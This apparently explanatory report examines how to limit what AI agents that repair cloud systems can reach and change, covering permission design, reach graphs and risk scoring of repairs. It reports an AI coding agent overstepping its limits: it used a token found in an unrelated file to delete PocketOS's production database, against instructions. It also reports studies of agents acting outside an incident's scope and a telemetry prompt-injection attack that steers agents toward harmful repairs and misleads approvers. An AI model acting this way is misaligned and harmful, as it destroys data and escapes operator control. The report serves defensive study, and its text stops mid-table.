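The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves. It does not delete resources such as servers, databases and storage; AWS expects people to do that with their own credentials. It does not alter permissions boundaries, the caps administrators place on what an identity can do, because that would loosen the agent's own controls. And it does not pass a role to another service, for example by launching a server with its own role, because the server might then do things that the agent cannot.

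The agent can perform an operation only if the role allows it (R), the operator approved it for the resources involved (A), it is on the supported list (L) and it is not one of the fixed refusals (F). In set notation, the operation must be in (R ∩ A ∩ L) \ F.

Under the ready-made policy, the refusal to delete is the only one of the agent's own refusals that adds a restriction. The policy already excludes IAM, the identity service, whose operations include altering a permissions boundary and passing a role. The agent's refusal to do those two things would matter only if a customer wrote a broader role. The online shop's agent could not rebuild the checkout under these rules, just as it could not under Azure's ban on deletions. It also could not launch an extra checkout server if the server needed its own role to read the shop's database.

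Each AWS session covers one operation, so its permissions are much narrower than those of Azure SRE Agent, which borrows an administrator's rights for a whole task. However, AWS requires approval for every change, so a repair with five changes needs five approvals.

The breadth of the role still matters with sessions this narrow, because AWS controls the supported list, the fixed refusals and the software that writes the session policies. If AWS adds an operation to the list, customers with the ready-made policy receive it without changing anything. If a bug puts the wrong operation into a session policy, a role that covers only rollbacks and capacity will probably stop it, but the ready-made role probably will not. AWS tells customers to limit the role to the actions they want. Writing such a role takes some work, and the agent will have to hand over more incidents, but the customer gets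 a limit that does not depend on the agent's software.

### A refused firewall rule and a repaired route

Takayama tried the agent within days of the launch, on two faults from a demonstration that AWS provides. For one fault, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included putting a rule back. When Takayama asked it to carry out the plan, the system blocked the change because adding an inbound firewall rule was not a supported action, even though the role's policy allowed the operation.

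The other fault was a broken connection through a NAT gateway, which lets servers on a private network reach the internet. The agent planned to create a new network route, an operation on the supported list. It asked for approval, and once Takayama clicked the button, it created the route and the application recovered.

Two staged faults are not much evidence of how well the agent repairs real systems, and AWS may have extended the list of supported operations since August. But the trial shows that an agent's limits can be too loose and too tight at once. The role would have allowed somebody to switch off the account's audit records, which reconnecting a database doesn't require, while the list left out an operation that the agent's plan needed. Narrowing the role would have removed unnecessary permissions, but no change to the role would have made the database reachable, because the role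 already covered the firewall rule.

AWS may have left firewall rules out because a mistake with one can expose a database to the whole internet. The same operation can restore a deleted rule or let anybody in, depending on the network addresses in the command, so an agent allowed to use the operation by name could do either. AWS could support a narrower operation that only restores a rule exactly as it was before the incident.

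### Small permissions with large effects

Permission to roll back a service often includes permission to deploy any version of it. Many release systems have no separate rollback operation, so an engineer redeploys with an older version number. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, the rollback command rewrites a service's specification to match an earlier one. An account that can do this can usually write a different specification too. With this permission, the shop's agent could return the checkout to yesterday's version, but it could also deploy a two-year-old version with a known security hole or, unless another control prevented it, a program the shop did not write.

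Permission to change the checkout's configuration is also riskier than it sounds. The agent needs it to correct the card payment processor's address, but anyone with that permission can also replace the address with a fraudster's. Raising a limit, the most common kind of repair among AWS's examples, can shift an overload to the database behind the service or run up a large bill.

A permission covers a set of commands, and a company should judge it by the most harmful command in the set. Commands differ in their operation, their target and the values they contain, such as a version number or an address. According to AWS, a session policy limits the operation and the target. The operator has to check the values, and may not notice a wrong version number at 3 a.m.

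A company can restrict the values too, by giving the agent a fixed procedure instead of the underlying permission. The shop might write a small program that returns the checkout to the most recent version that ran for a full day without errors. The agent could start the program but not choose the version. The program would still need permission to deploy, so the shop would have to prevent the agent from editing it. But if the last healthy version no longer worked with the shop's database, the agent could not try the one before it.

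### What changed at re:Invent

AWS kept the approval requirement at its re:Invent conference in December 2026 but gave the agent a more orderly way to carry out repairs. AWS's *Document history* (2026) lists new documentation for mitigation plans, dated December 2. An operator runs a plan one stage at a time, completes any manual steps, and can stop the plan or roll back its changes. In its current product description, AWS states that the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve".

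On November 20, shortly before the conference, AWS expanded the agent's directed actions in five outside products, including GitHub, where many companies keep their code, and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call engineers. Each connection needs its own permissions in the outside product, so a customer who reads only the AWS policy will not see everything the agent may change.

The announcement that could matter most for permissions was AWS Greenlight, a separate service that went into preview on December 1. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that a company writes rules for its agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. AWS presents this as a remedy for the delays caused by agents waiting for people to review their decisions. If it works as described, a company could give an agent a broad role and rely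 on the rules to keep it within narrower limits.

The company would still have to write the right rules. Suppose the rule is that the agent may deploy only versions from the shop's archive. Greenlight might prove that the agent will always obey it, but the agent could still deploy the two-year-old version with the security hole.

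## How an agent's reach extends across systems

When the online shop's agent deploys a version of the checkout, that version runs under the checkout's own identity, with permissions the agent may lack, such as writing to the customer database. Because the agent decides what the checkout does, it can affect anything the checkout can. An administrator who reads the agent's role won't see this, because the role lists only permission to deploy one service.

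### Reach and blast radius

An agent's reach is everything it could affect with its authority, directly or through other systems. An action's blast radius is what that action affects if it goes wrong, so it cannot exceed the agent's reach. Suppose the agent rolls back the checkout and the old version crashes. Customers cannot pay, but everything else works, so the blast radius is the checkout. The agent's reach is much larger and may include systems it has never touched.

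Researchers use these terms in different ways. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to other agents, uses "maximal blast radius" for something close to reach. In its scheme, the infrastructure gives each resource r a cost between 0 and 1, and each agent p has a budget. The agent's maximal blast radius is

BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

Here R(S(p)) is the set of resources within the agent's scope, blast(r) is how much of the budget a resource uses, β_max is the agent's budget ceiling and β_consumed is how much the agents have already used. The paper proves that this set cannot grow when one agent delegates to another, provided that each agent passes on no more scope or budget than it has, but real clouds often don't meet this condition.

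Reach is easiest to work out on a graph. Each identity and each resource is a point, and a link from one point to another means "can change" or "can act as". The agent's reach is every point that can be reached by following links from the agent. The calculation starts with the agent, adds every point one link away, then every point one link away from those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. *TAC* (2023), a method for detecting identities that can gain excessive permissions in a cloud, uses the same kind of calculation, passing permissions along the links until nothing changes. "Can act as" links are especially powerful. In the *CloudLens* (2024) model, an identity that can assume a role gains all of that role's permissions.

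In the graph, "can change" should mean that the agent can control what a program does. An agent that can edit the checkout's code decides how the checkout uses its own access, so the path continues to the systems the checkout can reach. The path ends at the checkout if the agent can only restart it, because the agent can then interrupt the program but not choose what it does next.

### What one permission reaches in the checkout

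Suppose the only permission the shop's agent has is to edit the checkout service. The checkout runs under an identity that can write to a database shared with other services. The same identity can read three stored credentials for the shop's accounts with the card payment processor, an email company and the warehouse.

| Step | Newly within reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checkout service | 1 |
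| 2 | The checkout's identity | 2 |
| 3 | The shared database and the shop's accounts with the payment processor, the email company and the warehouse | 6 |
| 4 | Card refunds, emails to customers and warehouse orders | 9 |

The agent's role names only one of these nine things. The shop can reduce the total without changing that role. If it stops the checkout's identity from reading the email and warehouse credentials, the agent can no longer reach those two accounts or the two systems behind them, which leaves five. If it replaces the permission to edit with a fixed rollback procedure that the agent can start but not alter, the agent can no longer put its own instructions into the checkout, so it can reach only the checkout itself.

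A plain count gives a refund system and a mailing list equal weight. In a large company, it may also show that almost everything connects to almost everything else, which doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore measures how far apart two resources are in the company's hierarchy. If the smallest unit that contains both is D levels below the top, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before the sensitivity factor, two resources are 1/2 apart if they share only the whole company, 1/8 if they share a department and 1/32 if they share a team. Each level divides the distance by four while sensitivity can at most double it, so a link between departments always ranks above a link within one.

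This ranking helps a security team decide which links to examine first, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a repair is. Parisel notes that any two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so reading a database and deleting it count as equally close.

The graph also goes out of date, because administrators add permissions during a project and do not always remove them. Parisel's *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) examined machine identities at a large Azure customer and found persistent patterns of growing privilege that a one-time check would miss. A company that calculated its agent's reach at installation should therefore recalculate it regularly.

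### Passed roles and service identities

Many AWS services need a role to work, and whoever sets up the service passes one to it. In an example from AWS, Alice has no permission to perform any action in S3, Amazon's file storage. If she can pass another service a role that allows S3 actions, that service can perform them on her behalf. The service then has more permission than the person who set it up, so the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* no longer applies. AWS's own remediation agent refuses to pass any roles.

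Administrators can limit which roles an identity may pass, and AWS advises against leaving this unrestricted because of the risk of "unintended privilege escalation". Misuse is also hard to spot afterwards, because passing a role is a permission rather than a command and AWS does not log it. An investigator has to find the log entry that shows when the service that received the role was created or modified.

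Kubernetes has a similar problem, because its programs run under service accounts and administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, named areas for different teams or applications. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can create programs in a namespace implicitly gains the access of every service account there, because a new program can run under any of them. The program can also load the namespace's stored secrets. The guide calls boundaries within a namespace weak and recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

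A Kubernetes rollback rewrites a specification that includes the service account the program runs under. If the shop's agent can write any specification for the checkout, it can make the checkout run under the account of another program in the same namespace. Putting the checkout in its own namespace removes most of this extra reach.

A permission that looks read-only can still let an agent make changes. One Kubernetes "get" permission lets its holder run commands inside every program on a machine, bypassing the audit log. A company that sets up "read-only" access for its agent by selecting every "get" permission would grant this one too.

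A stored token, a string of characters that a program presents to prove its identity, is a simpler way to extend an agent's reach. Anyone who can read the token, including an agent, can act as its owner, wherever it is stored.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent found such a token and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was trying to make a repair, although it was not a remediation agent. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's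 hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services and did not know that it also allowed other deletions. The agent sent Railway one command, which required no confirmation and deleted the production database within nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

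Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and the source of the token but differs from Crane's account, which says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, although the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes work in only one workspace, project or environment, while detailed permissions appear only in a separate scheme for outside apps. A token for changing the addresses of production services has to work in production, so even the narrowest suitable one might have allowed the deletion.

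They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway keeps disaster backups in another location. The recovery supports this. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Most of the disruption therefore probably came from the time it took to establish that the data could be recovered.

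Crane wrote in the post that 30 hours had passed without a clear answer from Railway about recovery. By then PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps in its data. The incident is often described instead as a 30-hour outage, as in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident database with an AI-generated summary.

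When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits what happened, but it is weak evidence because a language model's explanation after the event is not a record of what led to its decision. The agent also listed instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that the hosting company's systems have to enforce the limits.

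The path on the graph runs from the agent to the file, from the token in the file to the whole Railway account, and from there to the volume with the database and its backups. A review of the agent's intended access to staging would have missed this path. PocketOS could have blocked it by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, or Railway could have done so by offering a token that could only change web addresses.

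Railway instead made the deletion reversible. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway now applies the same delay to commands sent by programs and to the backups. An agent can still order a deletion, so its reach is unchanged, but people have two days to undo it. Abdelwahab also points customers to a newer connection for AI tools, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through it. That can only be true of agents that use the connection. The PocketOS agent avoided Railway's existing safeguards by sending a command directly, and another agent could do the same with any powerful token left in a file.

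### Name servers, load balancers and spare capacity

Systems that share something can fail together, as PocketOS's database and its backups did, even if no identity has access to both. Name servers translate the names that programs use for one another into network addresses, so a wrong entry can cut off every service that looks up that name. This happened on a large scale in the AWS outage of October 2025. Load balancers distribute requests among copies of a program, and several services often share one load balancer. If the shop's agent changes a setting on a shared load balancer to help the checkout, it may also redirect requests meant for the search page.

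Spare capacity is easier to overlook, because an agent can use it up while changing only its own service. Suppose the shop has room for 20 more program copies and the agent starts 15 extra copies of the checkout. If the search service then needs ten more, it can get only five, even though the agent has no permission over search and never sent it a command. The Kubernetes documentation describes a more extreme case, in which an identity allowed to create objects creates enough of them, or large enough ones, to overwhelm the store that holds the cluster's settings. Quotas on how much each identity may create reduce this risk.

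To include these effects, the graph needs links from each shared resource to whatever depends on it. In the shop, customer accounts, stock and deliveries also use the checkout's database, so adding these links raises the agent's reach from nine systems to 12. The agent can damage a system through such a link without having full control of it. For example, it could stop the stock service by overloading the database, but it could not rewrite that service's code.

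*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) measured how often agents act outside the part of a system that has failed. It gave each agent a running demonstration application, such as an online shop, and introduced about 60 faults over an hour. A fault's "affected scope" was the set of services it could disturb through the application's dependencies. A general-purpose agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna had the worst result, directing 34.9 percent of its actions at services outside the affected scope of the incident it was working on. The same agent running on Kimi K2.5 directed 21.7 percent of its actions at such services. Several other agents took no such actions.

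Staying within the scope did not guarantee a good result for users. Tian and colleagues counted the user requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds and compared the total with a run in which nobody intervened. The total was higher with the agent in seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, though in one case by less than 1 percent. The most harmful combination increased the total by about half, yet only 1.5 percent of its actions were outside the scope. A fixed set of repair rules without a language model also increased the total, by 11 percent.

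The percentages probably overstate how often a current agent acts in the wrong place in normal operations, because the tests were harsher, with about six faults active at any time, and neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, a rule confining the agent to the affected services would not have prevented most of the harm by the worst performer, because nearly all of its actions already obeyed that rule.

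### Repositories, tickets and other clouds

An agent that can send code to a repository can sometimes change production even if administrators have restricted its direct access. On Railway, administrators can hide an environment's settings and logs from ordinary members, but as Abdelwahab notes, those members can still trigger deployments by sending new code to the repository. An agent with a member's access could therefore change a production system without seeing its settings or logs, and would have trouble noticing if its repair had failed.

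Connections to other clouds create similar paths. If the checkout's identity can read a credential for a second cloud, the agent's reach extends to that cloud, and an administrator who checks the roles in only one cloud will miss it.

An agent can also extend its reach by writing something that another agent reads. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write to a resource that the other can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as running both ways, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. LaunchDarkly's triage agent needs no permission to write code, but if it writes a mistaken ticket, the implementation agent may write the wrong code. Parisel accepts that being able to influence an agent does not amount to controlling it, and in this case the validator agent or the engineer who reviews the change may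 catch the mistake.

Least privilege does not capture this well, in Parisel's view, because a reviewer who checks each permission in such a chain separately can find them all harmless. An agent that approves requests is another example, since it may decide who gets customers' data without having access to the data itself. A language model that approves changes through one of Azure's hooks has this kind of power, and a list of the resources it can change would not show it.

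### Many agents and one faulty rule

Some components apply one rule to a whole system. Kubernetes can send every new or altered object to an admission webhook, a program that checks the object and may change it before the cluster accepts it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, whoever controls the configuration of these webhooks can read any object the cluster admits and, with one type of webhook, alter it. An agent trying to limit the checkout's memory use might add a rule that limits every program instead. Each program that needs more memory would then fail the next time it starts, so the failures may be spread over several days.

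Many agents with narrow roles can together cause the same damage as one agent with a broad role. Suppose the shop has 40 services, each with its own agent that restarts the service when responses become slow. If a network fault slows all 40 services, the agents restart the entire shop at once. Each agent affects only the one service its role allows, so reviewing any single role would not reveal the problem. The agents could also prolong the outage, because services respond slowly while starting up, which may trigger another restart.

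Limiting each agent separately would not stop 40 agents from restarting their services at once, but a shared limit would, such as a rule that no more than two services may restart at a time. The budgets in *Bounded Agents* could provide such a limit if all 40 agents shared one budget. The infrastructure deducts from the budget before each action, so two agents cannot both use the last of it. However, a shared limit also slows recovery when all 40 services do need a restart.

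### Text that steers the agent

Besides the graph of what an agent can affect, a company needs to know who can influence the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other records where the text an agent reads came from and where it can go. When an agent proposes an action, the system should use both graphs to check whether the agent has the authority to take it and whether the text that prompted it came from somebody entitled to do so.

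A visitor to the shop's website has no permissions on its infrastructure. But if the agent acts on text the visitor left in the logs, the visitor can affect anything within the agent's reach, unless an approval rule or other control prevents it.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested this danger on telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces about itself). They acted as an outsider with no special access and no knowledge of the system's internal workings, and tried to make a repair agent accept a false explanation of a problem and choose a harmful repair, such as returning a service to a version with known security flaws. They tested two kinds of agent on three demonstration applications in isolated environments. Across 180 trials, the agents proposed the repair the attacker wanted 90 percent of the time on average.

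The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 84 percent against the more capable GPT-4.1. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and the difference between them suggests that newer models would resist the attack better, so a rate near 90 percent is not a good estimate for a current agent. A lower rate would still be a risk, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

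Human approval offers less protection here than it might seem. The agents often added correct details to the false diagnosis, including the exact software version in use. Pasquini and colleagues warn that this makes the diagnosis more believable to the reviewer. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that an attacker may get a person to approve an action without much thought because the agent has presented it as urgent. The records would then show a permitted and approved repair, even though it went against what the company wanted.

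Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that alters the telemetry before the agent reads it. It first identifies which parts of the records outsiders can write. During operation, it replaces those parts with neutral labels, always using the same label for the same text so that the agent can still see when a value recurs. No attack succeeded when the trials were repeated with this defence. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the method did not impair the agents' normal performance.

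The defence relies on text from outsiders being of little use for diagnosis. This is usually true, but there are exceptions, such as when a character in one customer's unusual surname crashes the checkout. The agent would see that the same customer appears in every crash, but it would not see the character. An engineer could still find it in the original records, which remain available to people. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that the defence may miss text in records without a regular structure and does not protect an agent whose tools an attacker has compromised.

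*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes changing the records themselves, so that systems report operational facts in a fixed format and keep untrusted text separate. None of the 50 attacks on each version of the design succeeded. This is encouraging, but 50 attacks are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

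Telemetry can mislead agents even without an attacker. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of repair agents on live systems, unrelated disturbances led agents to wrong conclusions about the cause of a failure. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already investigating. Removing outsiders' text from the logs would not prevent these errors, because the misleading signals came from the system itself.

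## Judging the risk of a single repair

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a safe repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 39.5 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. Limiting an agent's reach caps the damage it can do, but a company also needs a way to tell which repairs within that reach are dangerous.

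### Reads, reversible changes and irreversible changes

The simplest scheme divides actions into reads, reversible changes and irreversible changes. The agent may read and make reversible changes on its own, but needs a person's permission for an irreversible one. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system for responding to cyberattacks that works this way. The system may isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, but a person must authorise it to wipe data or destroy a credential. It must also write a script for reversing every action it proposes.

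Even reads have exceptions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for a query, may call a function with other effects. An agent that has read customer records can also leak them in its next message. They therefore propose a finer scale:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
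| R1, restorable | The agent puts the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

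An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. If the online shop's agent edits the checkout's configuration by mistake, it can restore the old version from the release system, but customers start using the faulty checkout within seconds. A strict reading of the last condition rules out almost any change to a busy production service.

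Waghmare and Sufi drafted risk ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. A review by one person with an AI assistant cannot establish which ratings are right. But some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which cannot be determined from a tool's name.

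### Reversible repairs that do harm

Restarting a server brings the program back but loses any data held only in its memory. A restart is low-risk for a search page, which usually loses nothing important, but may be irreversible for a checkout server, which may have charged a customer's card without yet recording the order.

Moving traffic loses no data, but it can still be risky, depending on the time of day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell (taking one group of machines out of the load balancer), which may be low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. Google therefore assesses the risk of each proposed action using the time of day, other releases in progress, active incidents and how much more failure the service's reliability target allows.

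Being able to reverse a repair limits how long any harm lasts, but not how severe it is in the meantime. Suppose each of the shop's two regions can serve 1,000 requests a second. At 3 a.m. each receives 200, so either region can easily take over from the other. At the evening peak each receives 700, so moving all traffic to one region would send it 400 more requests a second than it can serve. If an engineer reverses the move after five minutes, 120,000 requests have already failed, and the shop has lost sales to customers who gave up.

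In the design described in *SENTINEL-RL*, the system simulates isolating a machine on a model of the network before it isolates the real one. It does this even though isolation is reversible, because the machine might be the only working name server.

### Rollbacks and the changes in between

A rollback can remove security fixes released after the version it restores, even though it looks especially safe because that version once worked. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this risk the "Intervening Pull Request Problem".

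Suppose the shop's version 41 ran well for a week, version 42 closed a security hole at 6 p.m., and version 43 introduced the wrong payment address shortly before 3 a.m. Returning to version 42 would correct the payment address and keep the security fix. But a procedure that returns to the latest version with a full day of healthy operation will restore version 41, because version 42 ran for only nine hours. Customers can then pay and the alarm clears, but the security hole is open again and the error rate does not reflect it.

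The faster a company releases changes, the more of them a rollback removes along with the faulty one. If a company releases 12 changes an hour and needs half an hour to notice a fault, a rollback removes the faulty change and about five others. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineering organisations hope to quadruple the number of code changes with AI. At four times the rate, a rollback after the same delay would remove about 23 others.

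Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the problem on a small scale. In Git, the version-control system most developers use, an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another. A command to go back one step removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. In a test with text files, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit in all eight trials. A merge, which compares the saved copy with the later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four trials where the two had edited separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged.

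A company can remove a faulty release in the same selective way, by reversing one change and keeping the later ones. A feature flag is the fastest way to do this, if the developers put the change behind one. But changes in different places can depend on each other. If version 44 needs a setting that version 43 introduced, removing only version 43 breaks version 44. The new combination has also never run in production, unlike the old version.

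A repair's risk class must depend on the action, its target (including any version or address in the command) and the state of the system at that moment. A rollback is safe if nothing important has changed since the old version, a restart is safe if the service has no unfinished work, and a shift of traffic is safe if the other region has spare capacity. Fixed classes still work for actions at the extremes, such as looking at a graph of error rates, which is always safe, or deleting the only copy of the customer database, which never is.

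### Two sets of repairs and a constraint

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, nevertheless start with a fixed list. Each company divides its permitted repairs M into a low-risk set and a high-risk set:

M = M_low ∪ M_high

M_low contains actions with well-tested ways back. M_high contains those with long-lasting side effects and those that alter what other software relies on, such as a change to a database's structure. The survey recommends writing this division into enforced policy and not into the agent's instructions. The choice of a repair then becomes an optimisation:

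a* = arg min over a ∈ M of [Impact(a) + λ · Risk(a)], subject to g(a, E, Π) = 1

A possible repair is written a, and a* is the one with the lowest total. Impact(a) and Risk(a) are penalties that each company or test must define, and λ sets how heavily risk counts. E is the evidence the agent has collected, and Π is the company's policy. The function g is a check outside the agent that returns 1 if the repair may go ahead. A repair that fails this check is rejected, however low its total.

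The definition of impact must include the harm from letting the outage continue as well as the disruption that the repair causes. If it covers only the disruption, the formula will favour a harmless action that fixes nothing, such as restarting an idle server.

Bilal and colleagues add conditions that depend on the system's current state. The slowest requests must be likely to finish within a time limit, the service must have enough of its allowance for failures left, the repair must not affect too many users, and critical services must remain reachable. The same shift of traffic could therefore meet these conditions at 3 a.m. but not at the evening peak.

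The survey presents all this as a template and does not test it. None of the 13 operational agent systems that Bilal and colleagues examined demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism, so a company that puts rollbacks in its low-risk set has to rely largely on its own tests.

### Scoring a repair from past incidents

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, estimate the missing numbers from records of earlier repairs. Their agent can carry out a repair, ask a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing among these options, that should

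maximise E[Σ γᵗ · reward(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · cost(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

E is the expected value, t numbers the decisions, sₜ is the state of the system and aₜ is the agent's choice. The reward is 1 for a resolved incident, 0 for a partial repair or a handover to a person, and negative for a failure. The cost counts false remediations, which are repairs that fail or make matters worse. The factor γ gives later decisions less weight, and ε is the company's limit on false remediation.

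This constraint applies to the average, so it could still permit an occasional disaster. Dai and colleagues therefore also check each repair against three limits:

risk(s, a) = [b(s, a), 1 − ρ(s, a), u(s, a)]

The blast radius b estimates how much of the system the repair will disturb, based on the dependencies between services and on what happened within 60 seconds of earlier repairs. The reversibility ρ is the predicted probability of a successful rollback. The uncertainty u measures how much the predictions of five separately trained models differ about the outcome.

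The agent calculates these three numbers for every candidate and rejects any that breaks a limit on any of them. It then picks the remaining repair with the highest estimated value, and carries it out only if that value exceeds the estimated benefit of asking a person. Keeping the numbers separate preserves differences that an average would hide. For instance, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70 percent chance of success. But in the paper's example, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

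In one test, a payment service had lost part of its network connection. The usual remedy was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and spread the problem to six other services. The restart's irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for that situation, so the agent rejected it and drained the service's connections instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

The full experiment used Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services, and 11 kinds of artificial fault. Dai and colleagues compared their method with a runbook (a fixed list of repairs for each fault), a language model without a risk check, and several other learning methods. Their method resolved 78.6 percent of incidents, with a false remediation rate of 11.2 percent. The runbook resolved 76.1 percent, with a false remediation rate of 18.3 percent, and the language model resolved 72.4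 percent, with a rate of 21.4 percent. Without the three limits, Dai and colleagues' method had a false remediation rate of 20.1 percent.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because it handed 36.5 percent of decisions to a person, and incidents that the person resolved still counted as successes. The runbook never asked for help. The definition of the cost suggests that the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, including those handed over. If so, at least 17.6 percent of the repairs the agent carried out itself were false, at best slightly below the runbook's 18.3 percent, and most of the improvement over the runbook came from acting less often. A fairer comparison is with methods that asked for help about equally often. The best of these had a false remediation rate of 13.8 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for this method.

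The method also exceeded its limit, ε, which Dai and colleagues call a hard requirement. They measured 11.2 percent with a limit of 10 percent, and 7.8 percent with a limit of 5 percent. They acknowledge that the limit holds only approximately, and only if the past records cover the situations the agent will meet, which nobody can verify in practice. In this study, a simulated operator produced the records. The agent chose from 12 fixed actions and could not specify a version to return to, so the experiment provides little evidence about rollbacks that remove intervening changes.

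### Dry runs and test copies

A company with few records of similar incidents can rehearse the repair instead. The easiest rehearsal is a dry run, in which the infrastructure processes a command and reports the result without changing anything. Google requires dry-run support in every system its agents use, so that the agent, its safety checks and human reviewers can predict an action's outcome and blast radius. A dry run easily catches a misspelled server name, but it may accept the wrong payment address because the address is still valid text.

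Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, go further with GuardedAct, which tries each repair on a simplified copy of the system. A language model receives the diagnosis and proposes a ranked list of repairs of five types: restarting, draining, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back configuration. The copy consists of small stand-in programs connected like the real services. It replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the effects of the repair for 60 seconds. The blast radius of a repair a is

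B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three links of the target. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute in which the repair leaves it degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest requests take over 50 percent longer than before the repair or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. GuardedAct then calculates its "rollback confidence":

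RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) · (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The reversibility score r(a) depends only on the type of action, and Cai and colleagues set it using 30 recoveries they labelled by hand. If RC(a) is at least θ, normally 0.6, the repair goes ahead automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it.

For the shop, suppose the checkout has a traffic weight of 0.5 and the basket service a weight of 1.0. A restart degrades the checkout for half of the simulated minute and the basket for a tenth of it, so its blast radius is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.35. With similar made-up estimates for the other repairs, the results are as follows:

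| Repair | r | B at 3 a.m. | RC at 3 a.m. | B at peak | RC at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the configuration | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
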